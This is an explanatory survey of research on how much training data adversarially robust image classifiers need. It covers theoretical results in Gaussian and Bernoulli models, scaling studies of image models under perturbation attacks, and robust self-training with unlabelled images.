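In some settings, one labelled example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but training a robust one takes many, even though every label is correct and a robust classifier exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple kind of artificial data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Their results concern sample complexity, the number of training examples a method needs to reach a stated error.

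### Two noisy classes

In the Gaussian model, the average input is $+\theta$ for the positive class and $-\theta$ for the negative class, where θ is a list of $d$ numbers with Euclidean length $\sqrt d$. A typical entry of θ therefore has a size of about 1. Each input is its class's average plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. Because σ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, the noise in any single entry is much larger than the class average there when $d$ is large, but all the entries together still identify the class.

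The classifier averages $n$ training examples, after reversing the sign of the negative ones, and uses the result as its weights:

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i, \qquad \text{prediction} = \text{sign}(\hat w^\top x).$$

Each weight is the correct entry of θ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. On a normal input, the noise in the weights mostly cancels out, and the score is about $d$ in the right direction. An attacker can push every pixel against its weight, so the noise no longer cancels. As for any linear classifier, the attack lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1$, which is about $0.8\,\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$ when most of each weight is noise. The score survives only if

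$$d > 0.8\,\varepsilon d\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

Since $\sigma^2$ grows like $\sqrt d$, the number of examples has to grow like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 pixels, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, σ is 5 and ε is 0.5. A classifier that knew θ exactly would have a score of about 10,000, which an attack would reduce to about 5,000. The score's standard deviation would be only 500, so a robust classifier exists. The table shows how averaging approaches this classifier.

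| Examples averaged | Noise in each weight | Typical score | Standard deviation of the score | Loss of score under attack | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 20,300 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 10,800 | under 0.01% | about 71% |
| 9 | 1.7 | 10,000 | 970 | 7,800 | under 0.01% | about 1% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 10,000 | 800 | 6,500 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

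Someone who looked only at standard error would stop after the first example.

Schmidt and colleagues proved the general version. If σ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, one example gives a standard error of at most 1% with high probability. For perturbation budgets ε up to 1/4, a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples gives a robust error of at most 1%. For budgets below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example is enough to achieve both error rates.

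This is ordinary training, without attacks. More data makes the classifier robust because the average converges to θ, which in this case is a robust set of weights. The same isn't guaranteed for image networks, since ordinary training can leave them fragile even on their training images.

### Why a better algorithm would not help

Averaging is a crude method, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can succeed with far fewer examples, whatever model it uses and however much computing power it has.

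Their proof draws θ at random, with independent standard Gaussian entries, and asks what a learner can know about it after $n$ examples. The learner's best estimate is the average $\bar z$ of the examples (with signs reversed as before), shrunk towards zero:

$$\mu' = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z.$$

As far as the learner can tell, a new positive input is $\mu'$ plus noise, and a new negative input is $-\mu'$ plus noise of the same size. If no entry of $\mu'$ is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract $\mu'$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes are then pure noise around zero, and no classifier can beat a coin toss. The entries of $\mu'$ have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ such entries is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times bigger. So this attack is available whenever $n$ is small compared with $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/\log d$.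 Schmidt and colleagues showed that the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$ if

$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}.$$

With σ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, this matches the number that averaging needs except for the constants and the factor of $\log d$.

The attack uses a single change per class and depends only on the training examples, so it works against every model trained on them. This may be why adversarial examples transfer between models, which the frozen random weights in two-layer networks could not explain. But it does not explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues found between networks trained on different halves of MNIST, because when $n$ is this small compared with $\sigma^2$, the averages of two separate samples are nearly unrelated, and so are the attacks built from them.

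*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports the same growth for a different learner, the linear transformer, which is a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. It receives labelled examples as part of its input and classifies a new case without changing its weights. It needs only one example to get close to the best possible standard error, but a number of order $\sqrt d$ to get close to the best robust error. The noise here stays constant as $d$ grows, and the budget is close to the largest that leaves the classes distinguishable. The $\sqrt d$ growth can therefore occur without large noise, though this theorem covers only one type of learner.

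The requirement can also be much larger than $\sqrt d$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that adversarial learning can need arbitrarily many more examples than ordinary learning, as the artificial classes of Montasser and colleagues would suggest. It also proves that, for some classes of model, the number drops to the ordinary level if the classifier is allowed to fail on a small share of the possible perturbations. This guarantee is much weaker, because an attacker will look for the perturbations that make the classifier fail.

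### What the growth rate means for images

For CIFAR-10 images, $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt d$ is about 55. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, $d$ is 150,528 and $\sqrt d$ is about 388. The theorem gives a growth rate, so in the Gaussian model at a fixed ε, going from the smaller images to the larger ones multiplies the number of labelled examples needed by about 7. It doesn't support multiplying CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by 55 to conclude that a robust classifier needs 2.8 million, because the starting number for photographs is unknown.

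The constants in the proofs do not supply that number either. With 3,072 pixels and a budget of 1/4, the upper bound guarantees success with 222 examples if σ is at most 0.23. This is far more than needed, since a direct calculation shows that one example is enough with so little noise. The lower bound at the same size does not rule out success with one example, even if we raise σ to $d^{1/4}$, or about 7.4. It rules that out only above roughly 3.8 million pixels. The constants are good enough to prove how the requirement grows, but they are not much use for planning a dataset.

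There are also good reasons to doubt that photographs behave like the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues note that the noise in real images may be much smaller relative to the class differences. They add that an algorithm could do better with prior knowledge about θ, and convolutional networks already have some built-in knowledge of images. The model's noise is also independent in every pixel, whereas photographs vary mostly along a few dozen directions. Xiong and colleagues criticise the field more generally because most of the formal results in their survey rest on uniform, Gaussian or Bernoulli data and on assumptions that real datasets do not satisfy.

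### Pixels with only two values

The distribution of the data can matter as much as its dimension $d$. In Schmidt and colleagues' second artificial dataset, the Bernoulli model, every pixel is −1 or +1. The positive class has a fixed pattern of pixels, and the negative class has the same pattern with every sign flipped. Each pixel of an input matches its class's pattern with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for a standard classification error of 1%.

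For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the theorem applies when τ is about 0.233, which means each pixel matches its pattern 73% of the time. We can then compare three classifiers.

- A linear classifier that uses one training example as its weights has an average score of $4\tau^2 d$, or 170. The attacker removes $784\varepsilon$, so a change of 0.22 per pixel brings the average score to zero.
- A linear classifier that knows the pattern perfectly has an average score of $2\tau d$, or 365, and fails at a change of about 0.47. No amount of data can improve on this by much.
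- A classifier that first rounds every pixel to −1 or +1 undoes any change smaller than 1 before it computes the score. It is exactly as accurate under attack as on normal inputs, and one example is enough.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that linear classifiers need at least on the order of $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$ examples here. The useful budgets $\varepsilon$ for a linear classifier are of the same order as $\tau$, so this is again about $\sqrt d$, ignoring the logarithm. When $\varepsilon$ is above $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however many examples it is trained on. Rounding works because it uses the fact that only two pixel values are possible, which a linear classifier cannot do.

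MNIST images are almost black and white, so the researchers tried this on real digits. They replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with two fixed filters, $\max(0, x-\varepsilon)$ and $\max(0, x-(1-\varepsilon))$. The first filter erases any change of up to ε to a black pixel. Networks with these filters needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the filters brought the network close to the best robustness known at the time, with no other change to the model or its training.

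The original network could have learned these filters, and fixing them only reduced what it could express. So prior knowledge could make up for part of the apparent shortage of digits. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

### Training on parts of real datasets

To see whether images show a similar gap in sample complexity, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each subset had balanced classes and contained all the smaller ones. They included SVHN's extra images, for a total of more than 600,000, which let them see where performance levelled off as the training set grew. On each subset they trained ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones with several perturbation budgets, then attacked them all with 20 steps of PGD. They reported the best result at each size to measure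 the dataset rather than one particular model.

On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. On SVHN, standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. Ordinary training usually gave the best standard accuracy, while adversarial training with the largest budget tried gave the best robust accuracy for almost every test budget.

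These experiments are consistent with the theory that robustness needs more data, but they do not test the $\sqrt d$ rate. Testing it would require varying the dimension while keeping the task the same. The robust curves also come mostly from adversarially trained networks, not ordinary ones.

CIFAR-10 was too small to show where robust accuracy levels off. The adversarially trained network had a standard test accuracy of about 87%, but its robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images than on training images. Yin and colleagues set out to explain this kind of gap. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly, but some of the gap probably came from robust overfitting, which early stopping reduces without new images.

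### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, showed that a robust model can fall further behind an ordinary one on unmodified inputs as the dataset grows. If robust training only lacked data, the robust model should catch up.

They used Gaussian classes again, but with a linear loss, $-y\,w^\top x$, and a limit $W$ on the size of each weight. This makes the solution easy to calculate. Let $\bar z_j$ be the average of pixel $j$ over the training examples, with signs reversed for the negative class. Ordinary training sets each weight to $+W$ or $-W$ to match the sign of $\bar z_j$. Adversarial training maximises

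$$w_j\,\bar z_j - \varepsilon\,|w_j|,$$

so it makes the same choice if $|\bar z_j|$ is larger than ε and otherwise sets the weight to zero.

In this example, a single pixel has true class averages of +1 and −1, with noise σ = 2 and $W = 1$. The table gives the average score on unmodified inputs, where higher is better and 1 is the maximum.

| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | Gap | Adversarial, ε = 1.5 | Gap |
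|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At ε = 0.5, the gap widens and then closes. Chen and colleagues proved that this happens whenever ε is smaller than the class average μ in every pixel that carries any signal. When all pixels have the same μ and σ, the widening lasts until roughly

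$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu},$$

which grows without limit as ε approaches μ. At ε = 1.5, the gap never closes. The general condition for this is that ε is larger than the class average in every pixel.

In that second case, the attacker can shift both classes onto the same distribution, so robust classification is impossible. With few examples, noise sometimes pushes $\bar z_j$ above ε and the model uses the pixel anyway, which helps on unmodified inputs. More examples reduce this noise, so the model drops the pixel, which is useless under attack. Standard performance therefore gets worse with more data because the model fits the adversarial training objective more accurately.

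Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, looked at the loss of the robust model alone and reported three regimes. More data always helps against a weak attacker, but eventually hurts against a strong one, with ε at or above μ. When ε is just below μ, the loss on unmodified inputs falls, rises and then falls again as data is added, a pattern known as double descent.

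The double descent doesn't follow from the training problem as Chen and colleagues define it. With the solution above, the loss falls steadily for every ε below μ. At ε = 0.9, the average scores for 1, 4, 16 and 100 examples are 0.35, 0.51, 0.58 and 0.69. We get double descent if we give a weight the wrong sign, instead of setting it to zero, whenever $|\bar z_j|$ is below ε. The scores are then 0.31, 0.34, 0.20 and 0.38. But a weight with the wrong sign does worse under attack than a weight of zero, so it cannot be the robust solution. Wrong signs would also produce the final gap that Chen and colleagues state for a strong attacker, which is twice the one in the table. The middle regime therefore looks like a mistake, at least for this model. The widening gap remains after the correction, as does the harm from more data when ε is above μ.

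Linear loss measures the average score and not the share of correct answers, so Min and colleagues also studied a case that counts errors. It has $N$ columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier chooses a boundary height in each column, as close to zero as it can while making the fewest errors on the attacked training points. In a column with no training examples, the boundary stays at zero and classifies both points correctly. Suppose ε is more than 2μ and the classifier has one positive example in a column. To protect it, the boundary has to drop below the negative point, which is then misclassified. Each column with training data ends up half wrong, so the standard error is

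$$\frac12\left[1-\left(1-\frac1N\right)^n\right].$$

With 100 columns, this is 5% after 10 examples, 32% after 100 and nearly 50% after 1,000, although the classifier was perfect before it had any data.

The attacker in this case can move an input further than the distance between the classes. Yang and colleagues' measurements of that distance show that this is not true of image benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' condition is harder to dismiss, because it compares ε with the class averages. Averages of many photographs are blurry and may differ very little at any one pixel, so even a small ε could allow a strong attack on a linear model that uses raw pixels. Deep networks can use patterns that no class average shows, so the result is weak evidence about them.

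### When adversarial training costs accuracy

Adversarial training can also reduce standard accuracy when the attacker is weak and a perfectly robust classifier exists. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that it lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3%. The normally trained and adversarially trained networks both had 100% standard accuracy on the training images, so the loss appears only on new images.

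To find out why, they built a problem in which the model predicts a number. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input plus noise. A few inputs lie slightly to either side of a whole number and have the same correct output as the nearest whole number. The true function is a staircase, with a flat step around each whole number. A straight line fits nearly all the data and can be learned from a few examples. Adversarial training requires the output to stay constant around each training point, so the model has to fit steps.

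With 40 examples, many steps have no data, and the adversarially trained model does worse than the straight line. It catches up as the sample grows, and with 25,000 examples it does better, because it has also learned the rare inputs between the whole numbers. The training problem is convex, so training can find the best solution, and poor optimisation does not explain the worse result with few examples. Adversarial training reduces accuracy here when the robust function is more complicated than one that fits most of the data and there are too few examples to learn it.

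If every step has the same height, the robust function is a simple flat line, and adversarial training gives lower error at every sample size. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy on MNIST, most of all with few images. On CIFAR-10 it reduced standard accuracy, but by less as they used more of the training set. They extrapolated that enough data would eliminate this drop in accuracy. That fits the staircase example, but they could not test it beyond the 50,000 images they had.

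*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) also shows that adding correctly labelled points can hurt even a linear model. Among the solutions that fit all the training data, it studies the one with the smallest weights, the kind that gradient descent tends to favour. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1). The solution with the smallest weights is (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight. If we add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong.

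Whether the extra example helps depends on how much each input coordinate varies in the data. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the average squares of the first two coordinates, which we take to be uncorrelated, the expected squared error changes from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$. The extra example therefore increases the error when $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the error rises from 1 to 2.75.

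Raghunathan and colleagues proved that extra points cannot raise the standard error in this linear setting under any one of three conditions:

- The data varies equally in all directions, so small weights are the right preference.
- There is only one extra point, and it lies along one of the principal directions of the data.
- The original and extra points together span the whole input space, so no weight is left for the preference to decide.

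More data can meet only the last condition. In noiseless linear regression with $d$ inputs, $d$ independent examples determine every weight. Unlabelled inputs can also help, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a result that on the order of $\sqrt d$ of them are enough to close the gap in the Gaussian model.

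## Does ordinary training on more data make a network less fragile?

In the Gaussian model, a classifier that averages its examples becomes robust once it has enough of them. For deep image networks trained in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, more data helps considerably with changes that occur in real pictures, such as a drawing in place of a photograph. It helps much less, and less reliably, against small changes that an attacker computes from the network's gradient.

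### A comparison of 36 models

In the widest recent comparison, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some models learned from class labels, others, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learned to match pictures with their captions, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. The paper classifies none of the models trained on more than 14 million images as supervised, so results above that size are better evidence about adding images in general than about adding labelled ones.

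The attacker in these tests cannot see the network or its gradients. It applies a fixed type of change, which can be large as long as people can still recognise the object. The attack success rate is the share of images the model classified correctly before the change but gets wrong after it. The last two columns of the table give averages of the published rates for models at either end of the data range.

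| Kind of change | What it does | 6 models trained on 1.2 million images | 17 models trained on at least 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | Shifts hue, saturation, contrast or brightness | 10% | 9% |
| Circle masks | Lays semi-transparent circles over the picture | 63% | 52% |
| Polygon masks | Lays a denser pattern of coloured shapes over it | 65% | 46% |
| Swapped backgrounds | Pastes the object onto black or random patterns | 32% | 23% |
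| ImageNet-C | Adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage | 37% | 28% |
| ImageNet-R | Uses paintings, sketches and embroidery of the same objects | 53% | 12% |

Across all 36 models, the average attack success rate over the six categories followed

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{training images}).$$

Ten times as much data therefore goes with a fall of about 3.2 percentage points. The formula gives 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion.

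Much of this fall may be due to model size. Larger datasets mostly went into larger models, and the correlation between the two sizes was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, they got

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{training images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

With model size held constant, ten times as much data lowers the rate by about half a point, while ten times as many parameters lower it by 12.5 points. Increasing the data from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would then lower the rate by only 2 points.

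The half-point estimate is very uncertain. The paper gives no error bars, but refitting the same equation to its published scores gives a standard error of about 1.6 points on the data term, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the headline figure. The two sizes together explain only about 29% of the variation between models.

Pairs of models with the same architecture suggest that more data helps somewhat. A CLIP model trained on 400 million images had an average rate of 27.1%, and the same design trained on 2.5 billion images from a similar source had 24.3%. BEiTv2's rate fell from 25.4% to 20.1% when its developers fine-tuned it on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled collection, before the usual 1.2 million ImageNet images. The drops are about 3.5 and 5 points per tenfold increase in data. Two pairs are not much evidence, but model size doesn't differ within either pair, and the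 second pair concerns labelled data.

### Curated data and human performance

The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest average rate, 10.3%, although it learned from only 142 million images. The large SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models learned from about 155 times as much data and had rates of about 19% and 16%. Zimmerli and colleagues take this as a sign that careful selection of images can matter more than quantity.

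That is plausible, but DINOv2 also differs from SigLIP in how it learns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of curation. Model size also matters. All four DINOv2 versions in the study used the same 142 million images, and their failure rates ranged from 33% for the smallest to 10% for the largest. DINOv2 also did worse on paintings and sketches, where the largest version failed on 18% of images and the large SigLIP 2 on 4%. Its curated collection may contain fewer drawings than the web.

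The study also compared models with six people, who sorted masked pictures into ten classes.

| | No mask | Light mask | Medium mask | Heavy mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained on masked pictures | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2, second-smallest version | 100% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| CLIP, base size | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
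| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people are more robust at every level, but people scored higher than every model only under the heavy mask. Each human score is based on 150 judgements, so the differences under the lighter masks are too small to mean much.

The two ResNet-50 rows are more informative because both networks learned from the same photographs, but one had further training in which half of the images carried a mask. That training raised its accuracy under the heavy mask from 26% to 87%. It also protected against masks with other shapes and rotations, but less well against masks in colours the network had not seen. Adding masks to the training images therefore probably helped this network far more than additional ordinary photographs would have.

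None of these changes is the worst possible within a perturbation budget, so an attack success rate of 10% here does not mean robust accuracy is near 90%. Zimmerli and colleagues list their focus on black-box attacks as a limitation and say future work should test whether the trends hold for gradient-based attacks.

### The same networks under a gradient-based attack

An earlier experiment by Google researchers allows a more direct comparison. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) took networks of the same designs that had been pre-trained on about 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million labelled images, then given their final training on ImageNet. The designs included ResNets, which are convolutional, and vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate.

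The researchers tested each network on natural shifts and under PGD with a budget of 1/255, a single grey level. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that its creators chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The table shows the average accuracy of the eight designs that have results on every test.

| Pre-training images | Unmodified images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | PGD at 1/255 |
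|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77% | 51% | 22% | 7% | 11% |
| 12.8 million | 84% | 64% | 36% | 23% | 15% |
| 300 million | 85% | 68% | 56% | 31% | 14% |

Average accuracy on paintings and sketches more than doubled, while average accuracy under attack rose by about 4 points and then stopped improving. Under attack, some models improved and others got worse. One of the smaller transformers, ViT-B/16, improved from 22% to 53% on ImageNet-R, but its accuracy under PGD fell from 14.3% to 5.4%. A large ResNet improved from 24% to 63% on ImageNet-R and from 7.3% to 19.5% under PGD.

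Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that pre-training on larger datasets improves robustness to adversarial changes. Their figures support this for all four ResNets and, more weakly, for the two larger transformers, but the two smaller transformers became less robust. The gains are also small compared with the accuracy still lost under attack. Even the network that did best under PGD fell from 82% to 25% accuracy when each pixel could change by one grey level. Most CIFAR-10 experiments allow changes eight times larger.

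*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found similarly mixed results using a stronger test called AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks now commonly used to measure robust accuracy. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K made two families of network more robust and a third, Swin, less robust. All the normally trained models did poorly, and their size made little difference, though size did help adversarially trained models. So the strong effect of model size that Zimmerli and colleagues found for masks and style shifts may not carry over to worst-case attacks on normally trained networks.

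Results with DINOv2 also show that a larger model is not automatically safer. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) attacked a system for spotting abnormal images with PGD at 8/255. The version built on the smallest DINOv2 model held up best, scoring 6 to 13 points higher at image level than the versions built on the two larger models. The system included its own defence, so the result does not show how the plain models would rank.

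### Models trained on very large collections

Systems built on today's large image models can still fail almost completely under attack. OpenVLA, a model that controls robots, processes images with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two of the families that did best in the black-box tests. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which PGD at 16/255 cut OpenVLA's success rate on a set of robot tasks from over 95% to under 5%. That budget is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the result does not show how well the model would handle a barely visible change.

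A network fine-tuned from a large pre-trained model can inherit that model's vulnerability to attack. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness*, found this in networks fine-tuned from a model pre-trained on ImageNet, and traced it to features carried over from that model. A large pre-training set can therefore reduce the number of labelled examples a new task needs without making the fine-tuned network harder to attack.

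### Growing the dataset with generated images

The most optimistic result for ordinary training comes from Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*. They trained networks on growing subsets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they ran out of real images, they added synthetic ones from a generator and mixed them with real images to maintain standard accuracy. They then attacked the test images that each network classified correctly.

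At first, more data made the networks easier to fool, even as standard accuracy improved. Beyond a certain amount of data, the share of images that survived attack rose again, eventually to nearly 100%. That amount was smallest for MNIST and largest for CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness conflict only when data is limited.

Their measurements suggest another explanation for the rise. As the dataset grew, the networks' confidence approached 100% and the gradients with respect to the pixels almost vanished. FGSM and PGD need those gradients to find a harmful direction. If a two-class network scores the correct class 110 higher than the other, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of about $e^{-110}$, or $10^{-48}$. That is too small for the number format most networks use, so the computer rounds it to zero and the attack has no direction to follow.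 Multiplying a network's scores by a large constant would have the same effect without moving its decision boundary.

Sun and colleagues argue that the robustness is real, because they had not added any defence designed to hide gradients. But overconfidence can hide gradients without such a defence. Networks needed the most training data to resist the Carlini and Wagner attack, which usually works on the scores before they become confidences. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the attack's strength, but we would also expect it if some of the apparent robustness to the other attacks came from vanishing gradients. Testing the networks with an attack that needs no gradients would have helped to settle whether the robustness was real.

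The first half of their result also conflicts with earlier work by Stutz and colleagues, who varied only the number of real training images and found that better generalisation barely changed how often regular attacks succeeded. Both experiments used ordinary networks and small images, and neither showed that more real data gave reliable protection.

### Why natural shifts and worst-case changes respond differently

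A linear model shows how the same extra data can help with one problem and barely touch the other. Suppose the model predicts a number from several inputs that vary independently around zero, and the outputs in the training data include noise with standard deviation σ. If input $i$ has standard deviation $s_i$, then after $n$ examples the typical error in its weight is

$$\frac{\sigma}{s_i\sqrt n}.$$

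On normal data, the input has a typical size of $s_i$ in direction $i$. Multiplying this by the weight error gives a prediction error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$, whatever the value of $s_i$, so a direction in which the data hardly varies adds no more to the test error than any other. But an attacker can move the input much further in that direction than it would naturally go, which multiplies the weight error by a much larger number than $s_i$.

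With σ = 1, the errors are as follows.

| Training examples | Weight error where the data varies by 1 | Weight error where it varies by 0.01 | Prediction error from either on normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The model needs 100 million examples to learn the second weight as precisely as it learned the first from 10,000. If the data does not vary at all in some direction, as in the earlier off-manifold case, no number of examples is enough to learn the weight for that direction.

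Changing the kind of data can work much faster. Suppose the second input measures something that differs between photographs and drawings, and we replace 1% of the photographs with drawings in which it varies by 1. Its overall standard deviation rises from 0.01 to about 0.1, and the error in its weight falls tenfold without adding any examples. Large web collections probably help with ImageNet-R this way, because they contain paintings and sketches as well as photographs. Zimmerli and colleagues give the same explanation for the steep fall on ImageNet-R. They suggest that training sets contain far fewer examples of the noise and blur in ImageNet-C, where extra data helped less.

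Photographs are even less likely to contain the patterns that PGD produces, because the attack computes them for a particular network. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that patterns made for a vision transformer rarely fooled a ResNet trained on the same 300 million images, or vice versa. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points in the four pairs they compared, but the photographs in ImageNet-A were difficult for both designs. Networks trained on the same images therefore seem to struggle with many of the same natural images but respond differently to tiny artificial patterns. This difference may hold only when the patterns are small, since Szegedy and colleagues found that larger changes transferred more between networks.

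The linear model is only an analogy for a deep network, whose response to a change in one direction depends on the rest of the image. Still, it fits recent progress on natural shifts. *DINOv3* (2025) compares image models by training a linear classifier on top of each one. Between the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 91.1% on ImageNet-R and from 66.4% to 79.0% on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. On the standard ImageNet validation set, it rose only from 87.3% to 88.4%. DINOv3 is also a much larger model, so data does not explain all of the improvement. The column headed "A", for "Adversarial", is easy to misread because it reports accuracy on ImageNet-A, not accuracy under attack.

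Training a network against attacks can even make it less robust on natural tests while making it more robust to attacks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested ordinary CLIP and a version designed to be robust. The robust version did worse on ImageNet-A, with 34.2% accuracy, while SigLIP 2 did best on nearly all the natural tests. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's image encoder orders of magnitude less sensitive to pixel changes, and argues that this also makes the encoder less expressive. Ordinary fine-tuning on unmodified images also reduced the sensitivity, but only to some extent.

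Whether adversarial training worsens performance on unmodified images depends on the task. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), CLIP and DINO models adversarially trained at 4/255 were better than the originals at predicting which images people see as similar, both on unmodified images and under attack.

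## Does adversarial training on more data close the gap?

Adversarial training on more images narrows the gap between robust and standard accuracy but does not close it. On CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, extra images have helped to raise robust accuracy from about 55% to 74%, which is 20 points below the same network's standard accuracy. Very little of the gain depends on new human labels, and much of it is possible without new photographs.

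### Learning from images without labels

A network can fail under attack because it already misclassifies the unmodified image, or because the attack changes its correct answer. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, noted that the second failure is much more common. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was right about 87% of unmodified images and 46% of attacked ones, so it was already wrong about 13% of images, and the attack made it wrong about another 41%. Training a network to keep its answer when an image changes requires images but not their labels.

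Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, built a method on this idea, called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use this network to guess labels for the unlabelled images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Adversarially train a second network on both sets of images, treating the pseudo-labels as true.

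The first network doesn't need to be robust, because it only labels unmodified images. Uesato and colleagues used nearly the same method but added a second training target that involves no labels. For each attacked image, they also trained the network to match its current prediction on the unmodified version.

Both groups proved that, in the Gaussian model, unlabelled data can supply the extra samples that robust learning needs. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, a classifier built from one labelled input correctly classifies over 99.99% of normal inputs. It can therefore label 16 more inputs almost perfectly, and averaging those inputs using its labels gives nearly the same robust classifier as using 16 true labels. Uesato and colleagues proved more generally that one labelled example and a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of 1%.

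Carmon and colleagues covered a harder case, in which the first classifier may be wrong a third of the time. A wrong pseudo-label subtracts the class average where it should add it. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the average of the inputs shrinks from θ to about $(1-2p)\theta$, while the noise stays the same size. Making up for this takes roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-2p)^2}$$

times as many inputs, which is 1.2 times as many if 5% of the labels are wrong and 9 times as many if a third are. Irrelevant inputs are also costly. If only half of the unlabelled inputs have anything to do with the task, the proof needs twice as many relevant ones, or four times as many inputs in total.

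### How much the labels matter in practice

SVHN allows a clean test because its 531,000 extra images have labels that researchers can hide. Carmon and colleagues adversarially trained networks on these images with and without the labels.

| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
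| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

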